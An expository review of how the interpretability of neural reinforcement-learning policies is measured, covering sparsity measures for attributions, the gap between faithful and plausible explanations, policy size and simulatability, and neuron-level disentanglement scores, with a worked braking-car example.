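# Measuring the interpretability of neural policies: sparsity, faithfulness and their pitfalls

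## Policies, explanations and the two properties measured

A neural policy is a neural network that chooses actions, such as joystick moves in a video game, joint movements in a walking robot or braking in a car. Engineers usually produce one by reinforcement learning, in which the network acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that it collects more of them. The learned rule exists only as thousands or millions of numbers, so anyone who wants to know why the network brakes or turns needs a shorter explanation. Researchers have proposed many kinds of explanation and commonly score them on two properties, sparsity and faithfulness. Sparsity is how few parts an explanation uses, or how strongly its weight concentrates on a few parts. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the policy computes.

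### States, actions and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step the agent is in some *state*, its *policy* maps that state to an *action*, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The policy may be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action. Often the agent receives only partial information about the state, called an *observation*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, distinguishes states from observations but uses one symbol for both when the observation contains the full state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a lost game or a fall.

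The *return* is the total reward from a given step to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. If r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received after 15 steps is worth 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86 at the start, and after 17 steps it is worth 0.84. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

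The *value* V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows the policy. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The *advantage* is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the policy takes the 15-step route, so that V = 0.86. Moves that depart from the policy can differ greatly in how much return they lose. A detour that adds two steps has a Q-value of 0.84 and an advantage of about −0.02, while a move that ends the episode with no reward has a Q-value of 0 and an advantage of −0.86.

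The standard example of a game-playing policy is the Atari network of *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). A raw Atari frame has 210 × 160 pixels in 128 colours. Preprocessing turns it grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 × 84 pixels. The network receives four such frames together, 28,224 numbers in all, because a single frame cannot show which way a ball is moving. It outputs one Q-value for each valid action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. The joystick allows up to 18 actions, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games. The reward is the change in the game score, clipped to −1, 0 or +1.

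A walking robot has far fewer inputs. The policy for the four-legged robot in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) takes in 60 numbers: the velocity and rotation of the body, the direction of gravity, the commanded velocity, the position, speed and effort of twelve joints, and the twelve numbers of the policy's previous action. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a walking policy for the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. Its network has layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons and issues a new action every 0.02 seconds. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward two seconds (100 steps) ahead is weighted by 0.37. The experimenters kicked the robot three times, harder each time, and recorded its body height to see how it recovered. Someone watching might well ask which inputs made the robot step sideways.

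### The explanations that get scored

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of behaviour, or the choice of one action. Four forms of explanation matter most for measurement.

An *attribution* scores how much each input feature mattered to a decision. An attribution drawn over an image is called a *saliency map*. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps for agents playing Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders by blurring parts of the frame and recording how the network's output changed. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the maps highlighted the top of the wall while the agent was opening a tunnel towards it. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement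 Learning*, point out that these maps cover only the current state and leave out plans, goals and earlier events. Saliency maps also don't show how the network uses the regions they highlight. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a photograph whose saliency map for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute".

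A *surrogate* is a simpler model, often a decision tree, trained to copy the policy. Saulières counts 34 works that build surrogates, half of them using trees, and another 54 that train a readable policy from the start. Gajcin and Dusparic describe an experiment in which a deeper tree earned more reward in a Mario game, but its decision paths were longer and harder to follow.

Other researchers look inside the network for *internal features*, patterns of activity with a recognisable role. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, suggest that one neuron of a walking policy might track the phase of the gait and another the recovery from a slip. To identify each neuron's role, they fit a decision tree to its activity, which describes the role as conditions on the robot's state. A *sparse autoencoder*, which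 serves a similar purpose, is a second network that represents the first network's internal activity with a few active features out of many.

Finally, there are *written reasons*. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes free-text justifications of an answer from chain-of-thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before the answer. Language models are relevant here because text generation is a sequence of decisions, as Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) note in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Written reasons are easy to read but hard to test. An experimenter can delete a highlighted word from the input and measure the effect, but a free-text justification isn't part of the input, so it can't be tested this way.

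Of the 238 papers in Saulières's survey that deal directly with explaining reinforcement learning, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method. The field also has no unified set of metrics.

### Faithfulness is not plausibility

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made this distinction central to evaluation. They call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. They wrote about language processing, but the distinction applies equally to policies. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training ensures that they reflect the computation they are supposed to explain. In their worst case, a judge reads a prediction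 that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's actual grounds.

Usefulness does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because they would learn that highlighted content words go with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer.

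Jacovi and Goldberg draw rules for testing from this. People should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Tests also should not use human-provided correct answers, because explanations of mistakes must be testable too. For example, a saliency map for Pong that highlights the ball looks right because human players watch the ball, whether or not the policy uses it. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat designers' claims that their models are inherently interpretable as claims that still need checking.

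Saulières, by contrast, wants at least a user study for every new method. The two demands are compatible as long as nobody reports a user study as evidence of faithfulness. Sun's thesis separates faithfulness from plausibility in this way, and adds utility (whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal) as a third quality.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation that simplifies a model loses information, so the two will disagree on some inputs, and a critic can nearly always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and task, and over which region of inputs. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness by the model's behaviour on a particular input. This is looser than a definition based on the model's reasoning process, since two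 networks can give the same outputs but compute them differently. They also show that established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### Why one property is not enough

It is easy to give a perfectly faithful explanation of any network. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) observe that a list of all the mathematical operations and parameters is a perfectly complete explanation. For the Go1 policy, that list would include 163,840 weights for the connections between the three hidden layers alone, and nobody could learn from it why the robot stepped sideways. Rudin argues for sparsity because people can handle only about seven items at once, give or take two, though she adds that sparsity does not help in every domain.

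A single short rule is well within that limit but may be false. Rudin's example is again about predicting reoffending, where most models use age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so a rule that predicts arrest from race alone can match such a model's predictions fairly well while misdescribing how the model makes them. *How do I fool you?* (2019) makes the stronger claim that, where input features correlate, an explanation can match every prediction of a model while using entirely different features. People may not notice, because human evaluators are strongly biased towards simpler descriptions, as Gilpin and colleagues report. They advise judging an explanation method along the whole curve from the simplest description to the most complete, which requires a measure of each property.

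Rudin goes further and argues that explanations of a black box must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. This is right for an explanation meant to reproduce everything the model computes, but a short rule can sometimes reproduce just the model's actions exactly, as a small example shows.

### The braking policy

Consider a car with three inputs, each 0 or 1. Inputs x1 and x2 are two sensors that flag a near obstacle, and x3 flags high speed. The policy computes a score

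s = max(x1, x2) + 0.5·x3 − 1

and the car brakes when s is above 0. A network with one hidden unit and a direct connection from x1 can compute this, because max(x1, x2) = x1 + max(0, x2 − x1). In normal driving the two sensors always agree, so only four of the eight possible states occur.

| x1 (sensor 1) | x2 (sensor 2) | x3 (high speed) | Score s | Action | Occurs in normal driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
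| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | no braking | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | no braking | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no braking | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | brake | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no braking | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | brake | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no braking | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | brake | yes |

The rule "brake if either sensor flags an obstacle and the speed is high" gives the right action in all eight states, but it loses the scores, so −1, −0.5 and 0 all become "no braking".

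Dropping sensor 2 from the rule gives a sparser one, "Brake if sensor 1 flags an obstacle and the speed is high", which is right in every state that normal driving produces. It fails in state (0, 1, 1), where sensor 1 misses an obstacle that sensor 2 catches, because the car brakes and the rule predicts that it won't. The matching rule for sensor 2 fails in state (1, 0, 1). Both rules make the same predictions as the correct one on any record of normal driving, so such a record can't distinguish the three. "Brake at high speed" is shorter still, but its error shows up immediately on an open road, in state (0, 0, 1). Explanations can be checked against the known formula in this example, but no such check exists for the Atari and Go1 networks.

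The braking policy sorts eight inputs into two classes, as a classifier might. Unlike a classifier's labels, however, a policy's actions help determine its later inputs. When the car brakes in state (1, 1, 1), it slows down, x3 falls to 0, and the next state is (1, 1, 0). The states a policy reaches through its own actions are its *on-policy states*, and a copy that acts slightly differently may reach others. An action can also have delayed effects, as when failing to brake leads to a collision many steps later. Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that the causes of a decision may lie in the agent's past or in its future. In their example, an agent on a grid moves right because it picked up a blue key some steps earlier and the blue lock is on that side.

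## Sparsity of the explanation of a single decision

The explanation of one decision is usually a list of N numbers, one for each input feature. In an attribution the numbers can be positive or negative, while in a mask they run from 0 (hide the feature) to 1 (keep it). A sparsity measure reduces the list to one number. Several measures are in common use, and which of two lists is sparser can depend on the measure.

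### The formulas

Let c_i be the absolute value of feature i's score, or its mask value. Let p_i = c_i / (c_1 + … + c_N) be feature i's share of the total.

| Measure | Formula | A sparser list has |
|---|---|---|
| Count | number of features with c_i > τ | a lower count |
| Fraction kept | count divided by N, or the average mask value | a lower fraction |
| L1 norm | c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N | a lower norm |
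| Entropy | H = −Σ p_i ln p_i | a lower entropy |
| Gini index | G = 1 − 2 Σ p_(k) · (N − k + ½)/N, with shares sorted from smallest to largest | a higher index |

When the threshold τ is 0, the count is the number of non-zero attributions, which *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Martínez, 2020) uses as a measure of complexity. The entropy measure H comes from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020). H is 0 when one feature holds all the weight and ln N when all N features share it equally, so e^H can be read as an effective number of features.

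The Gini index began in economics as a measure of wealth inequality. It is 0 when all features have equal scores. If k of the N features have equal nonzero scores and the rest have scores of zero, it is 1 − k/N, so even a single-feature explanation reaches only 1 − 1/N.

### Two attributions for one braking decision

In state (1, 1, 1), both sensors flag an obstacle, the speed is high, and the braking policy's score is 0.5. The simplest attribution method sets one feature at a time to 0 and records how far the score drops. Setting either sensor to 0 leaves the score at 0.5, because the other sensor keeps the maximum at 1. Setting the speed x3 to 0 lowers the score to 0, so the attributions are (0, 0, 0.5).

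*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, treat the features as players who share a payoff. Let v(S) be the policy's score when only the features in the set S keep their values and the others take a replacement value, here 0. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the sets it could join. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) gives the standard form for n features:

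φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. For sensor 1 there are four such sets:

| S | Weight | Score without sensor 1 | Score with sensor 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no features | 1/3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| sensor 2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| high speed | 1/6 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| sensor 2 and high speed | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

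The weighted sum is 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5. Sensor 2 has the same value by symmetry, and high speed adds 0.5 to every set it joins. The Shapley values are therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which sum to 1.5, the full rise from −1 to 0.5.

A third attribution comes from switching the features off one after another without restoring them. In the order sensor 2, sensor 1, high speed, the drops are 0, 1 and 0.5.

| Attribution method | Scores (x1, x2, x3) | Non-zero | L1 norm | Entropy | Gini |
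|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature removed at a time | (0, 0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Features removed in sequence | (1, 0, 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 1.5 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0 |

Removing one feature at a time gives the best result on every measure but misses both sensors. A reader would conclude that the car brakes because it is going fast, the rule that fails on an open road. The sequential attribution is sparser than the Shapley values because it assigns the effect of both sensors to one of them. Removing sensor 1 first would have assigned that effect to sensor 2 instead, with identical sparsity scores. When inputs carry the same information, an attribution may therefore be sparser because it ignores a duplicate or chooses between duplicates arbitrarily. The Shapley values include both sensors, but a reader can't tell from three equal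 values that either sensor would have been enough.

Nguyen and Martínez saw that scores for individual features miss such interactions, so they proposed *effective complexity*. The method ranks the features by attribution, holds the top k at their actual values and lets the rest vary. The effective complexity is the smallest k that keeps the expected error within a chosen tolerance. For the attributions (0, 0, 0.5), the method fixes high speed first, but the car still fails to brake whenever both sensors read 0. Fixing either sensor as well makes it brake every time. With a small tolerance, the effective complexity is therefore 2, although only one attribution is non-zero. Unlike with the five measures above, computing effective complexity requires querying the policy.

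### Rescaling, added zeros and copies

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures from signal processing against six criteria, most of them borrowed from the study of wealth:

- Taking from a large entry and giving to a smaller one should lower sparsity ("Robin Hood").
- Multiplying all entries by the same number should change nothing ("Scaling").
- Adding the same amount to every entry should lower sparsity ("Rising Tide").
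- Duplicating the whole list should change nothing ("Cloning").
- Letting one entry grow very large should raise sparsity ("Bill Gates").
- Adding zeros should raise sparsity ("Babies").

Only the Gini index meets all six criteria. The L1 norm meets only Rising Tide. It changes when the entries are rescaled and stays the same when zeros are added. Robin Hood transfers don't change it either, which is why the sequential attribution and the Shapley values both have a norm of 1.5. The thresholded count also changes when the entries are rescaled.

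Two of the measures used on attributions differ from the versions that Hurley and Rickard tested. They count zeros, where papers on explanations usually count non-zero features, and their entropies use other normalisations. The behaviour of the versions defined here follows from the formulas:

| Measure | All scores × 10 | Zeros added | List duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurley and Rickard's requirement | no change | sparser | no change |
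| Non-zero count | no change | no change | doubles |
| Count above a fixed threshold | can rise | no change | doubles |
| Fraction of features that are non-zero | no change | sparser | no change |
| L1 norm | × 10 | no change | doubles |
| Entropy | no change | no change | rises by ln 2 |
| Gini index | no change | sparser | no change |

Rescaling matters for policies because the scale of their outputs is often arbitrary. Multiplying every reward in a game by ten multiplies the Q-values by ten but leaves the best action unchanged. If the braking score were divided by ten, the car would brake in the same states, but the Shapley values would shrink to 0.05 each, and the number of features above a threshold of 0.1 would fall from three to zero. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), which studies text classifiers, uses this threshold and prefers low but non-zero results, because zero means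 only that every score was small relative to the threshold.

Setting the threshold to 0 does not solve the problem. Hurley and Rickard call the count of nonzero values completely inappropriate for noisy data, because it treats a minute value like a large one. Many explainers also never output an exact zero, so their count would always be N.

The requirement that adding zeros increase sparsity suits signals better than explanations meant for people. Suppose the braking policy also received the radio's volume and ignored it. The Gini index of the one-at-a-time attribution would rise from 0.67 to 0.75, and that of the Shapley values from 0 to 0.25, although each explanation would still name the same inputs as before. For the same reason, a map spread evenly over 706 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 × 84 frame has a Gini index of 0.90, higher than the 0.67 of an explanation that names a single input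 out of three. Gini scores are therefore comparable only between explanations with the same set of features.

### What counts as one feature

Suppose a saliency map for Pong marks only the player's paddle, with equal weight on each of its 40 pixels. The map uses 0.6% of the pixels in the 84 × 84 frame. If the unit is instead the object, and the frame holds five (two paddles, the ball and two scores), the same map uses 20%. Changing only the unit from pixels to objects lowers the Gini index from 0.994 to 0.8, which makes the explanation appear less sparse. It also lowers the entropy from ln 40 ≈ 3.7 to 0, which makes the explanation appear *more* sparse.

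*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) groups pixels this way for Atari agents, summing the saliency of the pixels in each object. Summing favours large objects. If each of the paddle's 40 pixels scores 0.1 and each of the ball's 4 pixels scores 1, both objects total 4, and the Gini index over the two is 0. Averaging gives 0.1 for the paddle and 1 for the ball, with a Gini index of 0.41. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that saliency is sensitive to object size, which is partly why they compare the same objects across controlled conditions.

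*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) instead scales down the totals of larger groups. It evaluates 13 explanation methods on models that read documents. One method may score whole words, while another may score each number in a word's internal representation. Methods that score coarser units get lower complexity scores for that reason alone, so *DocXEval* converts all explanations to the same words and image patches before comparing them.

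Pixels are an arbitrary unit. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, trace the 84 × 84 frame to the first Atari networks, whose graphics-card code needed square inputs. They trained agents on the same games at resolutions from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112 and concluded from saliency maps that the policies' attention was more localised at higher resolutions. Testing this claim requires a measure that doesn't change with resolution. Going from 64 × 64 to 112 × 112 gives every object about three times as many pixels, which is much like copying the list of scores three times. The count triples and the entropy rises by about 1.1 even if the policy attends to the same things, while the fraction kept and the Gini index stay roughly the same.

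### Masks that are sparse because of a penalty

Papers on policies define sparsity differently, and a higher score is better in some but worse in others. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) train masks alongside the agent, one for each kind of reward (in the Atari game Gopher, for instance, hitting the gopher and filling its holes). They define sparsity as the size of the masked state divided by the size of the full state, so lower is sparser. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) train a network, VisionMask, to produce a saliency map for each action of a trained agent. Their complexity score is the Gini index of the absolute attributions, in per cent, so higher is sparser. A score of 90% would therefore mean a nearly complete mask in the first paper and a highly concentrated map in the second.

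Both methods also train for the property they later report. Lu and colleagues add an L1 penalty on the mask. Their method, R-Mask, kept 0.106 of the state in Gopher, against 0.488 for a version without the penalties on mask size and overlap. In Ms. Pac-Man the figures were 0.435 and 0.932. The paper's *fidelity* metric is the share of decisions that stay the same when the agent sees only the masked state. The sparser masks had higher fidelity in Gopher (84.6% against 79.9%) but much lower fidelity in Ms. Pac-Man (65.8% against 88.2%). A variant whose agent learns from the masked state kept only 0.00034 of the state in Ms. Pac-Man. Its mask was sparse because it hid things the agent needed, and the variant scored 19.8, compared with 29.9 without the two penalties.

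VisionMask's training penalises the distance between the average mask value and a chosen maximum area. On Super Mario Bros, Zuo and colleagues tried maximum areas of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and got sparseness scores of 79.0, 58.6 and 48.1. A mask that kept exactly those shares of the pixels and hid the rest would score 90, 80 and 60, so the order of the scores follows from the chosen maximum area. The agent chose the same action on the masked frame as on the original in 95.9%, 94.5% and 95.8% of cases. The sparseness score also depended on what replaced the hidden pixels. For the same agent and game, it was 62.3 when they were filled with the game's background and 28.5 when they were filled with black.

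The comparison with other explainers has similar problems. On Super Mario Bros, VisionMask scored 82.3 for sparseness. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to patches of similar pixels, scored 98.3, and RISE, which averages the effects of many random masks, scored 2.0. Zuo and colleagues attribute LIME's lead to its masks being binary, which is a matter of output format. Despite their very different sparseness scores, the masks from LIME and RISE preserved the agent's action about equally often (78.7% and 80.5%).

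Penalties can still be informative when varied on purpose. *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) strengthens the penalty to narrow the mask gradually, and ranks the regions that remain longest as the most important. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) builds the penalty into the policy, with a training loss that specifies the intended sparsity level. Reporting that level afterwards would only confirm that training had reached its target.

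Sparsity can also come from the network. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, 2018) trained image classifiers to withstand small malicious changes to their inputs. The same attribution methods gave markedly sparser maps on these classifiers than on ordinary ones, and the classifiers lost little accuracy. A comparison of explainers therefore has to use the same network for all of them.

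### What the score says about the reader and the policy

Sparsity is meant to make an explanation easier for people to understand. Chalasani and colleagues give the example of a loan decision, which customers, data scientists and regulators want explained in simple terms. If an attribution has only a few significant entries, the explanation can be reduced to those. A count in units that people recognise, such as objects or named sensors, is a reasonable estimate of how much they must take in. Other measures of sparsity are less closely tied to ease of understanding. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) calls the entropy definition computationally convenient but warns that it may not match how people think of complexity. Zuo and colleagues asked 63 people about VisionMask's maps, and over 89% found them helpful, but the participants saw no other maps, so the study can't show whether sparser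 ones are easier to use.

All five formulas use only the list of attribution scores, so the sparsity score gives no information about the policy. Hurley and Rickard also treat insensitivity to the order of the entries as a basic requirement, and every measure they tested satisfies it. Moving all the saliency in a Pong frame from the ball to an equally large patch of empty background therefore leaves the sparsity score unchanged. So does changing the braking attribution from (0, 0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0, 0), which attributes the braking to sensor 1 instead of speed.

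Bhatt and colleagues want explanations to be simple, but they accept that an explanation that spreads its weight over every feature may still be faithful. In their example with two features, one explanation is (−1, 0) and another is (0, 1). The two contradict each other completely, yet both have the best possible entropy, 0. Their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the worst possible entropy, ln 2, even if both features matter.

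## Size and simplicity of a whole policy

An attribution explains one decision, but a safety engineer who has to approve a robot needs to understand its whole policy. Researchers often use a policy's size as a proxy for how hard it is to understand. Size can mean how much there is to read in total or how much work one decision takes, and these two measures can rank policies in opposite orders.

### Total size and work per decision

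A decision tree tests one input at a time, and each answer leads to another test or to an action. Its size can be the number of tests, the number of nodes (tests and final actions), or the depth, which is the length of the longest route from the top to an action. The path length counts only the tests used for one decision. A linear policy computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. Its size, like a neural network's, is its number of weights. A program's size is its length in lines or bytes.

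A full decision tree of depth 10 has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 tests, but each decision uses only 10 of them. LunarLander, a standard task in which the agent lands a spacecraft, has 8 inputs and 4 actions, so a linear policy for it has 32 weights and uses all of them for every decision.

| Policy with 8 inputs and 4 actions | To read in total | For one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree of depth 10 | 1,023 tests | 10 comparisons |
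| Linear policy | 32 weights | 32 multiplications |
| Network with two hidden layers of 16 units | 448 weights | 448 multiplications |

The tree is the largest of the three to read and the quickest to apply.

Size also depends on how the policy is written. The braking network has five weights and a constant, but the linear rule "brake if x1 + x2 + 2·x3 is above 2" has only three weights and gives the same action in all eight states. A tree with three tests also gives the same actions if it checks the speed first, then sensor 1, then sensor 2. A tree that starts with sensor 1 needs four tests because it checks the speed on both branches.

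Path length also depends on where the car drives. The speed-first tree stops after one test in slow traffic but needs all three on an open road at high speed, in state (0, 0, 1). An average path length therefore means little unless it is taken over the states the policy visits.

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) uses the word *simulatability* for a person's ability to work through a model. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distinguish two senses of the term. The first is how hard it is to reproduce the computation that leads from a state to an action, which can be estimated from path length and the number of multiplications. The second is how hard it is to read through the entire policy, which depends on the total number of nodes, weights or lines. Kohler and colleagues criticise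 earlier work on tree policies for measuring interpretability by the number of nodes, because finding one action doesn't require reading the whole tree.

### Processor time and bytes as stand-ins for human effort

User studies are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues replaced the human reader with a computer. They measured the first sense of simulatability by the time a policy takes to compute one action, and the second by the policy's size in bytes.

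They started from networks that others had trained on 16 tasks, including simulated robots and Atari games. The Atari networks took properties of the objects on the screen as inputs instead of pixels. They then trained simpler policies to copy these networks: linear policies, decision trees, small neural networks and *oblique trees*, whose tests compare a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold. Repeating this with different sizes and training settings gave about 40,000 policies, 35,000 of them for classic control problems such as balancing a pole.

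Raw running times would have been misleading, because software libraries process whole arrays of numbers at once. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" each policy into plain Python code that performs one operation after another. Their example is a linear policy for MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The folded version is a single call to a prediction function. The unfolded version, with p for the car's position and v for its velocity, computes

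y0 = 0.969·p − 30.830·v + 0.575 (push left)

y1 = −0.205·p + 22.592·v − 0.630 (no push)

y2 = −0.763·p + 8.237·v + 0.054 (push right)

and picks the largest. At p = −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, a stationary car gets scores of 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the policy pushes right. If the car is already rolling left at v = −0.01, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, and it pushes left. A patient reader can thus discover that the policy tends to push in the direction of motion, at a cost of six multiplications per state.

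Unfolding the policies clearly changed their scores. Folded policies of the same type scored almost the same whatever their number of parameters, which contradicts user studies where people found larger models harder to understand. After unfolding, trees were faster than neural networks, which agrees with studies where people found trees easier than equation-based models. But when measured by size in bytes, networks could score better than trees with a similar number of parameters. This fits Lipton's argument that a compact network may be easier to read than a very deep tree.

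The agreement is weaker support than it seems. The cited studies on trees and equations tested classification models, and nobody asked people to read any of the 40,000 policies. Having two measures that give different orders also makes it easier to match at least one earlier opinion. Processor time also differs from human effort, because a processor multiplies 0.763 by 0.5 about as easily as it compares them, while most people find multiplying harder. Size in bytes goes up when a weight is printed with more decimal places.

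Kohler and colleagues also timed a program that proves properties of the small networks, for example that a lander near the ground never pushes itself downwards. They used 500 random queries per task and counted only those where the program proved that no state violates the property. Proofs took much longer for networks that scored worse on the two measures. The measures are therefore linked to another kind of computing effort, which matters for safety checks but is little evidence of how easily people can understand the networks.

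Kohler and colleagues ran the best policy of each type on each task for 100 new episodes. In LunarLander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, although many people expect interpretable policies to earn less. A small neural network offered the best compromise between simplicity and reward. In Pong the best compromise was a tree, and only policies above a certain level of simplicity solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise. But every policy was a copy of a trained network, so the Pong result may partly reflect which types are easiest to train as copies.

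No type of policy was best on every task. Fairly simple policies solved Pong, with 20 inputs, and the robot-running task HalfCheetah, with 17, but none solved the submarine game Seaquest, with 180. The number of inputs was also the best predictor of how long a good policy took to compute an action. A simple policy for Seaquest may still exist, because the experiment tried only a few policy sizes and one way of finding policies.

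Kohler and colleagues acknowledge several limits. If a program contains a loop whose length depends on the state, its unfolded size changes from step to step. Someone following a policy through an episode must also work through it many times, so the total time over the episode may matter more than the time per step. Using totals did not change the trade-offs they found, but in some tasks the length of an episode depends on the policy. They also did not study linear policies or networks in which many weights are zero.

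### One neuron, one behaviour

Wang and colleagues kept the neural network, fitted decision trees to its neurons, and used the trees to score how clearly each neuron represents one behaviour. They compared six compact designs on three tasks: swinging up a pendulum, running with HalfCheetah, and steering a simulated car from camera images. They examined 4 to 20 units in each design.

Each tree predicts a neuron's activity from the state, so each path through it describes a situation. The tree for one pendulum neuron had five paths, one of which was "angular velocity above 0.44 and angle above 1.44". Wang and colleagues used the paths from all the neurons as reference behaviours and computed three scores.

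*Response variance* is the variance of a neuron's activity among the states on the same path, averaged over paths and neurons. Activity is first scaled by the neuron's range. A low variance means that the neuron responds similarly whenever the description applies.

The *mutual information gap* asks whether one neuron stands out as the indicator of a behaviour. Mutual information, I(z; P), is the number of bits that a neuron's activity z provides about whether path P applies. The gap is

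(1/K) Σ_k [ I(z_best; P_k) − max_j I′(z_j; P_k) ] / H(P_k)

where K is the number of paths, z_best is the neuron with the most information about path k, j runs over the other neurons, and H(P_k) is the uncertainty about whether the path applies. The prime marks a correction for overlapping paths. It removes any information that a neuron provides about path k only because path k overlaps with the path that this neuron matches best.

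*Modularity* asks whether a neuron is informative about just one behaviour. For each neuron it is

1 − Σ_{k≠k*} I′(z; P_k)² / [ (K − 1) · I(z; P_k*)² ]

where k* is the neuron's best-matching path. The score is 1 if the neuron has no separate information about any other path.

The correction can raise the gap to its best possible value even when two neurons duplicate each other. Suppose a braking network had two neurons, each copying a different sensor, and an obstacle were present half the time. In normal driving the sensors agree, so each neuron provides one bit about the obstacle. Without the correction, the gap is (1 − 1)/1 = 0, which indicates the duplication. The correction removes the other neuron's bit because that neuron's best-matching path is equivalent to the path being scored, so the gap rises to (1 − 0)/1 = 1.

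Wang and colleagues tested whether the scores were related to ease of understanding by comparing them with three properties of the trees: the number of paths per neuron, the length of each path, and the number of new symbols a reader has to learn. Earlier research on people reading rule sets had linked such properties to response time and satisfaction. The table gives the range of the three rank correlations, with signs set so that positive values mean agreement.

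| Score | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response variance | −0.15 to 0.04 | 0.44 to 0.51 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Mutual information gap | 0.43 to 0.51 | 0.42 to 0.50 | 0.66 to 0.77 |
| Modularity | −0.11 to 0.16 | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.26 to 0.31 |

The information gap is the only score with a clear relationship in all three tasks, although response variance did about as well on HalfCheetah. The correlations are highest for driving, but they come from ranking only six networks. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

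A more basic problem is that the evaluation is circular. The reference behaviours, which Wang and colleagues call "pseudo-ground-truth", come from trees fitted to the same neurons they are used to judge. Response variance is close to the training error of those trees, since the fitting procedure is designed to make activity as uniform as possible within each path. The number and length of the paths also come from these trees. A correlation between the scores and explanation size is therefore a correlation between two summaries of the same trees, and both miss any behaviour that the trees can't express.

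Tree settings also affect the results. In the pendulum task, *neural circuit policies*, a sparsely wired design, had the largest information gap under the standard settings (0.37, against 0.30 for an ordinary fully connected network). When each path had to cover at least 20% of the data instead of 10%, the fully connected network had the larger gap (0.38, against 0.34).

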